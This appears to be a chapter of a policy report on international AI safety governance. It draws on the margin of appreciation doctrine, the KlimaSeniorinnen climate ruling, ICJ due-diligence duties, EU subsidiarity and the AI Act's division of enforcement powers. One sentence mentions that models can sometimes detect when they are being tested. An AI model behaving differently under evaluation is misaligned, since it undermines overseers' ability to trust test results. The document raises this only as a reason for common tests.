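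### Use outside European human rights law

The idea of a margin is older than the Convention. Born, Morris and Forrest (2020), in *A Margin of Appreciation*, trace its first known use by an international tribunal to 1925, when the arbitrator Max Huber heard British claims over damage from Spanish military operations in Morocco. Huber largely let the Spanish commanders judge whether the operations were needed, and thought an international court should step in only if they had clearly abused their discretion.

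The doctrine's place in international law generally is contested. Shany (2005), in *Toward a general margin of appreciation doctrine in International Law?*, argues that it belongs there, at least for some kinds of rules, because the reasons for restraint and flexibility that led national and European courts to adopt such doctrines also apply to other international courts. Megret (2020) similarly proposes using the margin to decide how far national criminal justice systems may depart from the central norms of international criminal justice.

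The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, had a chance to adopt the doctrine in its 2014 *Whaling* judgment. The 1946 whaling convention lets a state issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Australia argued that Japan's Antarctic research programme did not qualify. Japan replied that, under a margin of appreciation, it alone could decide whether to issue a permit (Cannizzaro, 2016).

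The ICJ did not accept that Japan's own view could settle whether the permits were for scientific research. It asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated research aims. By twelve votes to four, it found that the permits were not for scientific research within the meaning of the convention, partly because Japan had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill.

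The same test would suit the research exemption in the EU AI Act. A developer could call a powerful in-house model a research project for years, and a government that wanted to protect the developer could agree. An outside reviewer would ask whether the model's size, its uses and the number of people with access fit the research the developer described.

Born and colleagues think only the European Court of Human Rights should use the margin of appreciation. They report that other international courts have rejected it almost uniformly since 1948, and that the few investment tribunals to adopt it have produced erratic results. They find the European Court's own use of it inconsistent, though arguably justified by the Convention's text and particular historical setting. They say other courts should work out how much discretion a state has from the wording and purpose of the relevant treaty.

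The two sides may disagree more about the name than the practice. Shany's *All Roads Lead to Strasbourg?* (2017) explores whether the UN Human Rights Committee, which is thought to reject the doctrine, uses similar approaches under other names. The reasonableness test in *Whaling* also left Japan some choice about how to do its research. But Born and colleagues are right about the risk of a vague margin. The Strasbourg court can overrule a state's assessment. In a treaty without such a court, "margin of appreciation" could come to mean that each state judges its own compliance, as Japan wanted.

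### What to borrow for AI safety

The factors can still serve as questions about an AI safety rule, with some changes.

| Factor | Question to ask about an AI safety rule | Change from Strasbourg's approach |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | How badly could a weak rule hurt people? | Count people abroad equally |
| Consensus | Do countries disagree about the danger or only about the remedy? | Give most weight to countries that have studied the danger; don't treat silence as disagreement |
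| Who is better placed | Does the rule depend on knowledge of a society or of a model? | For knowledge of a model, defer to whoever can test it |
| Uncertainty | Is there good evidence for more than one method? | Allow less room where a mistake would be permanent |
| Decision process | Did the government examine the evidence and the alternatives? | Check that it also examined harm abroad |

For example, a country has a good claim to decide how AI tutors should discuss religion with its pupils, because the answer depends on knowledge of that country. That knowledge doesn't help it judge whether a model can break into a company network. The UK's AI Security Institute can test this as well for Brazil as for the UK, provided it has access to the model.

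The Court's usual starting point, that national authorities know best, does not apply to risks that cross borders. In *Handyside*, the authorities answered to the parents of the children they were trying to protect. A government that waives a safety test for its developers does not answer to most of the people who might be harmed. It should have to give reasons that those people could accept, even if its own voters approve.

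An AI safety treaty may have no court, so its drafters also can't adopt the margin of appreciation as a general clause and leave judges to work out the details. They would have to specify, for each duty, what countries may decide for themselves. For instance, they could let each country choose who tests a model for dangerous capabilities but require every country to have the tests done before release.

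## Court rulings on harm that crosses borders

The drafters of an AI treaty can learn from climate law, where judges have already decided which choices to leave to each country. In the leading European ruling, *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (April 2024), the European Court of Human Rights gave states little discretion over the aim of cutting emissions but wide discretion over how to achieve it.

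### The Swiss case

More than 1,000 Swiss women of pensionable age formed the association KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz in 2016, arguing that climate change disproportionately affects older women, for whom heatwaves are especially dangerous (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025, *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*). The association asked the government for stricter climate measures that November and received no satisfactory response. Two Swiss courts declined to examine the substance of its complaint, and in 2020 the association and four of its members took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

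The Court rejected the four women's own claims. To sue over climate change, a person must be intensely exposed to its effects and have a pressing need for individual protection. The judges found that the women could cope with the heatwaves by taking reasonable precautions. But they allowed the association to sue on its members' behalf without showing that any one member met the test for individuals.

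The Court found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had breached Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. The Court has long applied this article to pollution that seriously affects people's health or well-being. It also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association its right of access to a court.

Earlier environmental cases concerned a specific source of harm, such as a waste site. Greenhouse gases come from many ordinary activities and do harm through their total amount and a long chain of effects. The Court therefore declined to apply its older rulings directly and developed a separate approach for climate change.

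### Little room over aims, more over means

The European Court of Human Rights usually allows states some discretion over environmental policy. On climate change, it held that states have reduced discretion over their commitment to fighting it and the aims they set, but wide discretion over the means, including their policies and how they use their resources.

The judges gave several reasons for the reduced margin. Climate change threatens severe and possibly irreversible harm, and states had generally done too little about it for decades. They had also committed to carbon neutrality, which means emitting no more greenhouse gas than they remove. The effects of emissions are global, unlike those of pollution that stays within a state's borders. The two-country economic model also supports common rules when much of the harm crosses borders.

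States have wide discretion over how they cut emissions because the best way depends on a country's economy, geography and population. The choice also involves competing interests that the Court thought elected governments should balance.

To decide whether a state has stayed within its margin, the Court looks at five things.

| What the Court looks for | Situation in Switzerland |
|---|---|
| A date for carbon neutrality, and a carbon budget or other measure of total emissions until then | Net zero by 2050, in an act not yet in force; no measure of total emissions |
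| Intermediate targets and a path for meeting them | No targets in law for 2025 to 2030 |
| Evidence that the state is meeting its targets | Average cut of about 11% in 2013–2020, against a target of 20% by 2020 |
| Targets that reflect the best available evidence | A 20% target, although a 2009 government assessment said industrialised countries needed cuts of 25% to 40% |
| Timely and consistent action | Concrete measures for reaching net zero left for later |

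The Court considers these points together, so a failure on one does not necessarily put a state in breach. Switzerland had gaps in its legislation, had missed a target and had not set an overall limit on its emissions.

The gap in legislation was partly due to a June 2021 referendum, in which Swiss voters rejected a law that would have cut emissions by 50% by 2030. The government argued that voters had objected to the proposed measures rather than to the aim. The Court accepted that Switzerland could choose other measures, but it still had to have adequate rules, however it organised its lawmaking. A government whose parliament or voters reject an AI licensing law could likewise turn to audits, but it could not cite the vote as a reason to have no safeguards.

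### Why an overall limit matters

Suppose a country emits 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2025 and promises to reach net zero by 2050 (these figures are invented). If it cuts emissions steadily, it emits 500 million tonnes over the 25 years. If it makes no cuts until 2045 and then cuts steadily to zero, it emits 900 million tonnes. The country keeps its promise either way, but the second path adds almost twice as much carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

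A carbon budget shows this difference because it limits total emissions. The association estimated Switzerland's remaining budget by giving everyone in the world an equal share of emissions from 2020 onwards. For a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, Switzerland could emit another 0.44 billion tonnes. On roughly its planned path, it would use this up by about 2034, sixteen years before its net-zero date.

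The Swiss government replied that there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget. The European Court of Human Rights noted that Germany's constitutional court had rejected a similar argument and that EU climate law provides for indicative budgets. The European court doubted that any climate policy could be effective unless the state set a numerical limit on its emissions, but it did not require Switzerland to use a carbon budget or adopt the association's figure.

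Aims and means are therefore harder to separate than they first appear. A state can largely decide for itself how to measure emissions, but it must measure them, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it is pursuing the aim.

### The "drop in the ocean" defence

Switzerland also argued that its share of global emissions was small and that one country could do little about a worldwide problem. The European Court of Human Rights answered that each state has its own share of responsibility, based on its capabilities, and cannot excuse itself by pointing to other states, whether or not they are parties to the Convention. The Court also applied its usual test for failures to protect people, under which reasonable measures need only have had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

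Governments with frontier AI developers can similarly argue in their defence that if their own companies hold back, foreign competitors will release equally dangerous models anyway.

The Court's answer works well for accidents in training and testing, since one country can reduce the total risk even if others do nothing. It is weaker for open-weight models, because one country's restrictions lose most of their effect once an equivalent foreign model is free to download. A short delay for safety tests would still have a real prospect of reducing harm, but a permanent ban would be harder to defend on this ground. The argument about foreign competitors can therefore be a good objection to a particular measure, but it doesn't justify having no safeguards.

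### The duty to prevent harm abroad

International law had a rule against cross-border harm long before it dealt with climate change. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a smelter in Canada damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters and more than 40 sailors died. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships.

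The ICJ applied the duty to climate change in July 2025, in an advisory opinion the UN General Assembly had requested. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but they are authoritative interpretations of law that does bind them. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a summary by an environmental law group, says the judges agreed unanimously that states have legal obligations on climate change.

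The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, lets each country write its own national target. In its opinion, the ICJ held that this discretion is limited. A country's targets must become more ambitious over time, and all countries' targets together must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C, which the judges treated as the treaty's main goal. The Strasbourg court similarly gave states less discretion over their aims, although it was interpreting a different treaty.

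The ICJ also relied on customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them out of legal obligation. Customary law requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, which means taking the precautions a careful government in its position would take. The judges described the standard for climate change as stringent.

The customary duty also applies to countries outside the climate treaties. A non-member that doesn't cooperate with treaty members in an equivalent way has to show that its policies still satisfy the duty. According to ELAW, a state may also be responsible if it doesn't take the regulatory measures needed to limit private companies' emissions.

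This part of the opinion could matter more for AI than the Strasbourg ruling does. The United States and China are outside the European Convention, and no treaty sets frontier safety duties for them, but if customary international law required states to prevent serious harm from AI, it would still bind them.

But the ICJ was writing about the environment, and states have been more cautious about similar duties in computing. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but they presented this as a voluntary norm. The chain of responsibility is also longer for AI than for a smelter, since a developer may release a model in one country, an attacker may misuse it in a second, and the victims may live in a third. For now, the customary duty is more useful as a reason to write an AI safety treaty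 than as a replacement for one.

### A fixed aim for AI

Under a similar division for AI, all participating countries could accept one aim, that no developer releases a model that materially helps people carry out mass-casualty attacks unless adequate safeguards are in place. Each country could then choose between licensing, compulsory audits and liability (making developers pay for harm their models cause) to achieve it.

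Most of the Court's reasons for giving states little discretion over aims would apply to frontier AI, because the harm could be severe and irreversible and could happen in any country. The Court's five points also fit reasonably well. A government would need a defined danger level, tests at set stages of development, evidence of the results, regular updates, and rules that were in force before dangerous models arrived.

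The hardest part is deciding what "materially helps" means. Suppose researchers give two groups of 100 novices a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a biological weapon, and five people succeed in the group using web searches, while 20 succeed in the group using a model. One country might require safeguards when a model raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points, while another might require them only above 50. Both could say they had accepted the aim, but developers in the second country could release this model without safeguards.

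The Swiss ruling supports giving countries less freedom over how they measure AI risk than it gave Switzerland over how to measure emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same amount everywhere, so outsiders can compare countries that use different kinds of carbon budget. Results from different AI tests are much harder to compare, especially now that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Countries would therefore need to agree on the aim, a danger level and at least some common tests.

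The choice of means would also be limited. If a released model contributed to $200 billion of damage and its developer was worth $20 billion, the developer could pay at most a tenth of the cost. The threat of liability would be too weak, although compulsory insurance could make up part of the difference. Liability also takes effect after the harm, when the weights may already be public. It could supplement licensing or audits, but alone it would not reliably prevent a dangerous release.

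The older environmental rulings support this conclusion. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to adopt rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to apply them in practice. These rulings may suit frontier AI better than the climate ruling does, because a few known companies train the models and a regulator can require precautions at the source, as it can at a chemical plant. A court could then require states to supervise AI developers without first accepting that AI resembles climate change.

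### How far the climate analogy holds

The Court could hold states to an aim they had already accepted in the Paris Agreement and in their own promises of carbon neutrality. No treaty sets a comparable target for AI. A court that imposed one would be making a choice governments had not yet made, and would have much less justification for narrowing their discretion.

For some weapons, though, governments have already agreed on the underlying aim. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing biological weapons or helping other states acquire them. UN Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related technology. It is unclear whether those controls cover general-purpose AI models. Still, a country that objected to the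 proposed aim for AI would have to explain why it accepts the resolution but would let a company release a model that helps terrorists acquire these weapons.

No equivalent agreement covers loss of control over AI, and the one on cyberattacks is voluntary. The case for a fixed aim is therefore strongest for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

Scientists also agree less about the dangers of AI than about those of climate change. The European Court of Human Rights relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened in the case disputed the IPCC's findings, so the judges could treat the danger as established. The *International AI Safety Report* plays a similar role for AI, but it describes a field in which governments must often act before the evidence is conclusive.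 For example, testers can't run a real biological attack to find out how much a model helps, although they can measure hacking skill directly on simulated networks.

A state would still have some duties when the evidence is incomplete. In environmental cases, the Court doesn't expect a government to have comprehensive data on every point before it decides, but does expect it to study the likely effects first. Applied to AI, this reasoning supports a duty to test new models more strongly than it supports a ban on training them. The tests would also supply some of the missing evidence.

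A court would have less reason to distrust governments on AI than on climate, at least until they had had time to act. The judges could look back on decades of inadequate climate policy, but states have no such record on AI, where binding rules on frontier models are recent.

### Who can bring a claim

On the same day as the Swiss judgment, the Court decided *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others*. Six young people from Portugal had complained about the emissions of their own country and of 32 other states. The Court dismissed the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first. It dismissed the claims against the other states because a state's duties under the Convention apply mainly to people on its own territory. The judges thought an exception for emissions would give states duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

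If the Court took the same approach to AI, a Portuguese hospital attacked with a French model could not sue France. It could sue Portugal, but Portugal may have had no power over the developer. But a country's residents can protect foreigners indirectly. The Swiss women sued their own government, and any resulting cut in emissions benefits other countries too. If French residents forced France to strengthen a weak AI rule, people in Portugal and Brazil would also be safer.

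This works when a model threatens people at home as well as abroad, as a freely downloadable one usually does, but not when nearly all the danger falls on foreigners. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights would give foreigners more protection. In a 2017 advisory opinion, it accepted that a state can owe human rights duties to people abroad if it controls the activity that harms them.

Residents may also have difficulty suing. Before an attack, an individual would probably struggle to show an unusually high personal risk, and a case brought afterwards would come too late for the victims. The Swiss association avoided this problem, but the Court may not treat other associations the same way. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a later case about illegal dumping of hazardous waste, the Court refused to relax its rules for environmental groups, according to Wewerinke-Singh. It explained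 that climate change was special because it is a common concern of humankind and burdens future generations. An AI safety group could argue that catastrophic AI risks share these features, but it could not count on winning.

An October 2025 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights may help people abroad even though they can't sue. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, the Court found that Norway had not breached the European Convention on Human Rights by granting licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. But it held that a state must properly assess the climate effects before it allows production, including emissions from burning exported oil in other countries. By analogy, a government that approves the release of an AI model should assess how people could misuse it abroad as well as at home.

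### Judge Eicke's dissent

The British judge, Tim Eicke, cast the dissenting vote. He agreed that climate change was urgent and that the Swiss courts had wrongly denied the association a hearing, but he thought the majority had created a new right and a new duty with no basis in the Convention.

Wewerinke-Singh sets out three of the dissenting judge's objections. He thought the majority had come too close to letting associations sue on behalf of the general public, which the Convention doesn't allow. He also objected that it had in effect recognised a right to a healthy environment and had taken climate policy away from elected governments.

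Eicke also doubted the Court's expertise. Switzerland's latest report under the UN climate treaties was 297 pages long, and UN experts were due to review it shortly before the judges adopted their judgment. Eicke noted that the Court does not normally examine scientific evidence in such detail.

Wewerinke-Singh, who had intervened in the case, replies that the Court left elected governments considerable discretion because it did not set an emissions target. The majority also gave a democratic reason for judges to review climate policy. Future generations will suffer much of the harm from today's emissions but have no say in today's decisions, so governments may put short-term interests first. Foreigners are in a similar position when a government decides how strictly to regulate its AI developers.

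That argument justifies some outside review, but Eicke's objections would be stronger in an AI case because judges would have no agreed target to enforce and would have to assess tests that even specialists find hard to interpret. It would be better for governments to agree on the aim and the danger level, and for courts or other reviewers to check whether each country is meeting them.

### What Switzerland has done since

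Responses to the judgment in Switzerland ranged from celebration to calls to leave the Convention system, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, supervises compliance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space take 2* reports that the association, three groups of NGOs and Switzerland's national human rights institution urged the Committee to reject the Swiss government's account of what it had done to comply.

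In September 2025 the Committee strongly welcomed new Swiss legislation with targets and a timetable for net zero by 2050. Its decision, published as the Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), also noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". The campaigners disagreed with this fairly positive assessment. Greenpeace's *Implementation of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgement insufficient* says Switzerland still had no credible carbon budget compatible with 1.5°C.

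Both can be right, because a government can put a number on its emissions and still choose one that is too high. The Committee didn't say that Switzerland's figure was compatible with 1.5°C. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it required every country to set a danger level but let each decide how high.

The Committee kept the case open and invited Switzerland to consider creating an independent national body to monitor its climate policy. Boillet and Blattner (2026) report in *Death by a Thousand Cuts* that the Swiss government told the Committee on 30 September 2026 that it would not create one. They see the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment. Both had intervened in the case, so they are not neutral.

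On 4 December 2026 the Committee again declined to close the case. Corriere del Ticino's *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026) reports that the Committee saw "some risks" that Switzerland would not fully meet its 2030 targets. The Committee welcomed an external review the government had commissioned, but asked how Switzerland would strengthen its existing arrangements to ensure effective monitoring. Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026) describes this third review by the Committee as another rebuke. The Committee's next review is due by December 2027.

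The judgment has had some effect, since Switzerland now has much of the legislation it lacked. But more than two and a half years later, the Committee still can't be sure that Switzerland will meet its targets, and it has only been able to invite the country to create an independent monitor. Delays like this would do much more harm in AI, where open-weight models can match a restricted model's abilities within months. An AI treaty should therefore require independent checks from the start and let each country choose which qualified body does them.

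## Subsidiarity, and the choice between a minimum and a single rule

When the European Union legislates, it must decide which choices to leave to its member countries. The test in its treaties is the principle of subsidiarity, under which the Union acts only where member countries cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. If it acts, it must also decide whether to set a minimum that countries may exceed or a single rule that countries may not make stricter.

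### The test in Article 5(3)

The Maastricht Treaty made subsidiarity a general principle of EU law in 1993. The test is now in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union and applies wherever the Union shares power with its members. The Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, through national, regional or local government, and if the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Under Article 5(4), the law must also be proportionate, going no further than its aim requires.

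A Union-wide ban on AI in schools would fail the subsidiarity test, because each country can protect its own pupils. A Union-wide duty to test models before selling them would probably pass. If only Portugal required the testing, a developer could leave that market of about ten million people, but it would be much more reluctant to leave the Union's market of 450 million.

Misuse of open-weight models is a harder case. No member state can prevent it alone, but the Union can't do much better, because the developers of the leading open-weight models are in China and the United States. The subsidiarity test compares the Union only with its own members, so it can show that a member state can't solve a problem alone without showing that the Union can.

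### Tobacco, roaming charges and menthol cigarettes

An EU law also needs a legal basis, a treaty article that gives the Union power to pass it. For product rules this is usually Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. The limits of this power have restrained EU lawmakers more than subsidiarity has.

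The best-known example is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called *Tobacco Advertising*. A 1998 directive had banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled all of it after Germany challenged it. The judges held that differences between national laws and an abstract risk of trade barriers were not enough to justify it. Common rules on newspaper advertising could help trade because newspapers cross borders, but banning tobacco advertisements on hotel ashtrays and parasols could not.

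The Court did not rule on Germany's argument about subsidiarity because it had already decided the case on the lack of a legal basis. EU lawmakers passed a narrower ban in 2003, covering the press, radio and online services, and the Court upheld it three years later.

In *Vodafone* (2010), mobile phone companies challenged a regulation that capped the retail price of calls made while travelling in another EU country, initially at €0.49 a minute before tax. It also capped the wholesale prices that phone companies charged each other. One question was whether the EU should have left the retail price to national regulators. The Court answered that retail and wholesale prices depended on each other, so EU lawmakers could reasonably decide to cap both.

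The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro, gave a reason that applies better to AI. Roaming was a small part of each country's phone market, so national regulators had little incentive to prioritize it. A regulator has even less incentive to test a frontier model thoroughly if most of the people at risk live abroad.

*Philip Morris* (2016) concerned a directive that banned menthol cigarettes and required health warnings covering 65% of the packet. The Court held that the directive's trade and health aims were interdependent, so EU lawmakers could legitimately pursue both together even if countries could have protected health separately.

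Poland, where menthol cigarettes were popular, brought its own case against the directive and also lost. The Court said that subsidiarity does not limit the Union's powers on the basis of any one member state's situation. Yet according to Oates's decentralisation theorem, the countries that differ most from the others lose most from a uniform rule. The legal test therefore gives much less weight to differences between countries than the economic test does.

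### Why critics call the review weak

In the first thirty years after the Maastricht Treaty took effect, the Court of Justice did not annul any EU law for breaching subsidiarity. The judges ask whether lawmakers were entitled to conclude that the Union could achieve the aim better than member states could, rather than deciding that question themselves. They look for the lawmakers' reasons in documents such as the European Commission's impact assessment.

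The legal scholar Gareth Davies went further in a 2006 article, *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time*, arguing that the test takes the Union's aim for granted. If the aim is to have the same rules everywhere, countries acting separately can never achieve it, so the Union always passes. Stephen Weatherill, another EU lawyer, wrote in 2011 that *Tobacco Advertising* had become a "drafting guide" that showed lawmakers how to describe a measure so that it would survive a legal challenge.

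The judges have a reasonable defence, because a court has no special skill in forecasting whether 27 governments would protect people well enough without a common rule. But Davies's criticism matters for anyone who uses the test outside the EU. If the aim is "uniform AI safety rules", only a common rule can achieve it. "Preventing AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks" is a much better starting point because it leaves open whether countries need the same rule.

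As a political check, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law breaches subsidiarity. Each country has two votes, which a parliament with two chambers divides between them. If objections reach a third of the votes, currently 18 of 54, the Commission must reconsider the proposal, a procedure known as a "yellow card". The threshold is a quarter for police and criminal justice matters. The Commission may still keep its proposal if it gives reasons. If objections to an ordinary law reach a majority of the votes and the Commission persists, the European Parliament or the member governments can stop the proposal on subsidiarity grounds before debating its content.

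By 2024, national parliaments had reached the lower threshold three times but had never reached the higher one. The Commission withdrew a 2012 proposal on the right to strike, although it denied any breach of subsidiarity. It kept its proposals for a European public prosecutor in 2013 and for stricter rules on workers posted abroad in 2016.

The procedure also gives a parliament no way to object that the Union has left other countries free to endanger its own country's citizens. A parliament can object only that the Union is taking over too much. For frontier AI, leaving too much to each country is at least as serious a mistake as leaving too little.

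### What a common rule does to stricter countries

Minimum harmonisation sets a common floor, so a stricter country can keep its own law. Full harmonisation replaces national laws with the common rule, so a stricter country has to relax its law to match.

In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that Belgium could not keep its general ban on offers that tied one product to another, because a 2005 directive had fully harmonised the rules on unfair commercial practices and contained no such general prohibition. The case arose after the oil company Total gave its cardholders three weeks of free breakdown assistance when they bought at least 25 litres of fuel for a car, and a competing provider of breakdown assistance sued.

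A minimum leaves stricter countries more freedom than a single rule does, but sometimes less than it appears to. In the *Gallaher* case of 1993, an EU directive required health warnings to cover at least 4% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet, and Britain required 6%. The European Court of Justice let Britain apply the 6% rule to its own manufacturers. But the directive also guaranteed market access for packets that met the minimum, so Britain had to accept imports whose warnings covered only 4%.

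Letting countries apply stricter rules only to their own developers would be nearly useless for frontier AI, because most countries import all their frontier models. A stricter Portuguese test, for example, would protect hardly anyone if it covered only Portuguese developers. A common minimum for AI therefore has to let each country apply its stricter rules to foreign models too, at least where those rules address dangers and treat domestic and foreign developers alike.

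Full harmonisation also has advantages. Developers have one set of duties to learn, and governments can't use safety rules as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors. The loss of protection depends on how strict the common rule is, since a country that wanted nothing stricter loses none when the Union forbids it to go further.

### The opt-outs in Article 114

Article 114 lets a country depart from a harmonised rule in a few circumstances, but the country must notify the Commission and give its reasons. The Commission has six months to decide, or up to twelve in complex cases. If it doesn't decide in time, the country gets its exception.

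A country can keep an existing stricter law more easily than it can pass a new one. Article 114(4) allows it to keep one for reasons such as public security, health or the environment. In 2003, the Court of Justice held that a country could rely on its own, more cautious assessment of risk, and it annulled the Commission's refusal to let Denmark keep its tighter limits on nitrites in food.

A country that wants to introduce a new law under Article 114(5) must show new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that country that arose after the Union adopted its rule. The province of Upper Austria tried to use this exception to ban genetically modified crops. The Commission refused, and in 2007 the Court upheld the refusal because the province had not shown a specific problem.

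A country that wanted to introduce a stricter frontier safety test would almost certainly fail as well. Cyberattacks do not endanger the environment or, in most cases, the workplace. The requirement that the problem be specific to one country is even harder to meet, and becomes harder the more widely a risk spreads, because a model that helps attackers in Austria helps them everywhere.

Article 114(10) also allows an EU law to include a safeguard clause that lets countries take temporary measures under the Union's supervision, for instance to protect health or public security. A country could use such a clause to suspend a dangerous model while the Commission investigated, but not to keep a stricter standard permanently.

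### How the AI Act divides powers

The EU AI Act mixes these approaches. It sets one Union-wide rule for most products and models, and its first recital (part of the explanatory introduction) says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. But it leaves several choices to them.

| Subject | Articles | Who decides or enforces | May a country be stricter? |
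|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 53–55, 88, 101 | Only the Commission enforces | Generally no |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 8–15 | EU rule, mostly with national enforcement | Generally no |
| Live facial recognition by police | 5 | Each country, within EU limits | Yes |
| Protection of workers when employers use AI | 2(11) | EU minimum; countries may add to it | Yes |
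| Choice of national regulators | 70 | Each country | Not applicable |
| Fines, other than for general-purpose models | 99 | Each country, within EU maximums | Only up to the maximum |
| Supervised test environments | 57 | Each country runs one or shares one | Not applicable |

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which include the safety duties on frontier developers. The Act assigns much of this work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Article 3(47) treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. A national regulator worried about a model can ask the Commission to use its powers, but can't itself fine the developer.

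Central enforcement removes one reason to choose a base in a lenient country. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads the case against it. For Meta and Google that is the Irish regulator, which privacy campaigners have long complained was too slow. A frontier developer can't choose its regulator by choosing where to put its office. But if the Commission is too cautious, perhaps because it fears a trade dispute with the United States, no member state can take over.

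The EU AI Act sets a minimum standard for police use of remote biometric identification, which countries can make stricter. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a list of suspects. Article 5 bans police from using them live in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, police may use them only if their country has passed a law allowing it. A country can allow all, some or none of the exceptions, but it cannot add its own. Letting countries differ makes sense here because the practice mostly affects people in the country that allows it.

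Article 2(11) similarly lets countries and collective agreements between employers and unions give workers more protection against their employers' use of AI. Article 99 sets maximum fines, the highest being €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for large companies), and lets each country write its own rules within those limits. Countries can also decide whether and how much to fine their own public authorities. In what the Act calls a regulatory sandbox, a developer can test a new system under a regulator's supervision and guidance.

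The 2026 amending regulation, the digital omnibus, shifted some authority from member states to the EU. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the AI Office has had exclusive authority over some AI systems, as well as over models, since 2 August. Those systems include ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, among them AI in regulated products, law enforcement, border management, courts and certain financial institutions.

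A chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model therefore comes under the Commission's AI Office. If an unrelated German company builds a customer service tool on the same model, a German regulator supervises the tool while the Commission supervises the model. Which regulator supervises a product thus depends partly on who built it rather than on how dangerous it is. This still makes sense when the developer's own product and model are hard to examine separately.

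The lawmakers' reasons were largely practical. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) say that delays in setting up national authorities and technical standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also warn against inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. These are familiar grounds for central action under Article 5(3), though a delayed national authority may only need more time and staff.

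### A safety law based on the internal market

The AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114, which concerns the internal market, so safety does not explain every distinction it makes. Article 16, on data protection, supports some of the limits on biometric systems. The Act's statement of purpose lists improving the internal market before protecting people from harm. After *Tobacco Advertising*, the drafters had little choice, because the Union has no general power to legislate on AI safety and had to show that different national rules would obstruct trade.

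The Act therefore sets common rules to remove trade barriers as well as to reduce risk. A biased hiring tool mainly harms applicants in the country where the employer uses it, so the economic test would leave much of its regulation to each country. The Act harmonises the requirements anyway, because a software company would otherwise have to adapt the tool to 27 national laws.

In-house models show the opposite mismatch. An accident with one could harm people across Europe, but Article 2(8) generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. It is unclear whether a member state could fill this gap with its own law. The exclusion suggests that it could, but the first recital's reference to restrictions on "development" suggests that it could not. Lawmakers could resolve this by stating expressly that member states may regulate dangerous research where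 the Act does not.

The exception for national security also has little to do with where harm occurs. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves national security to the member states, although a military AI accident could easily affect a neighbouring country. The EU treaties reserve this area to each country, so the Act could not have brought it under common rules, however strong the safety reasons for doing so.

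The Act is therefore a useful model for dividing powers, with one authority for frontier models and national choice over policing and work. It is a less reliable guide to which safety rules need to be common. An AI treaty based directly on preventing cross-border harm could cover in-house models and exclude hiring tools.

### The American dispute over state laws

The United States has no subsidiarity test. Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on almost any matter that affects trade between states. Until it does, states can regulate products sold to their residents even if the effects extend beyond the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from pigs raised outside the state.

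President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states concerned. He called for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

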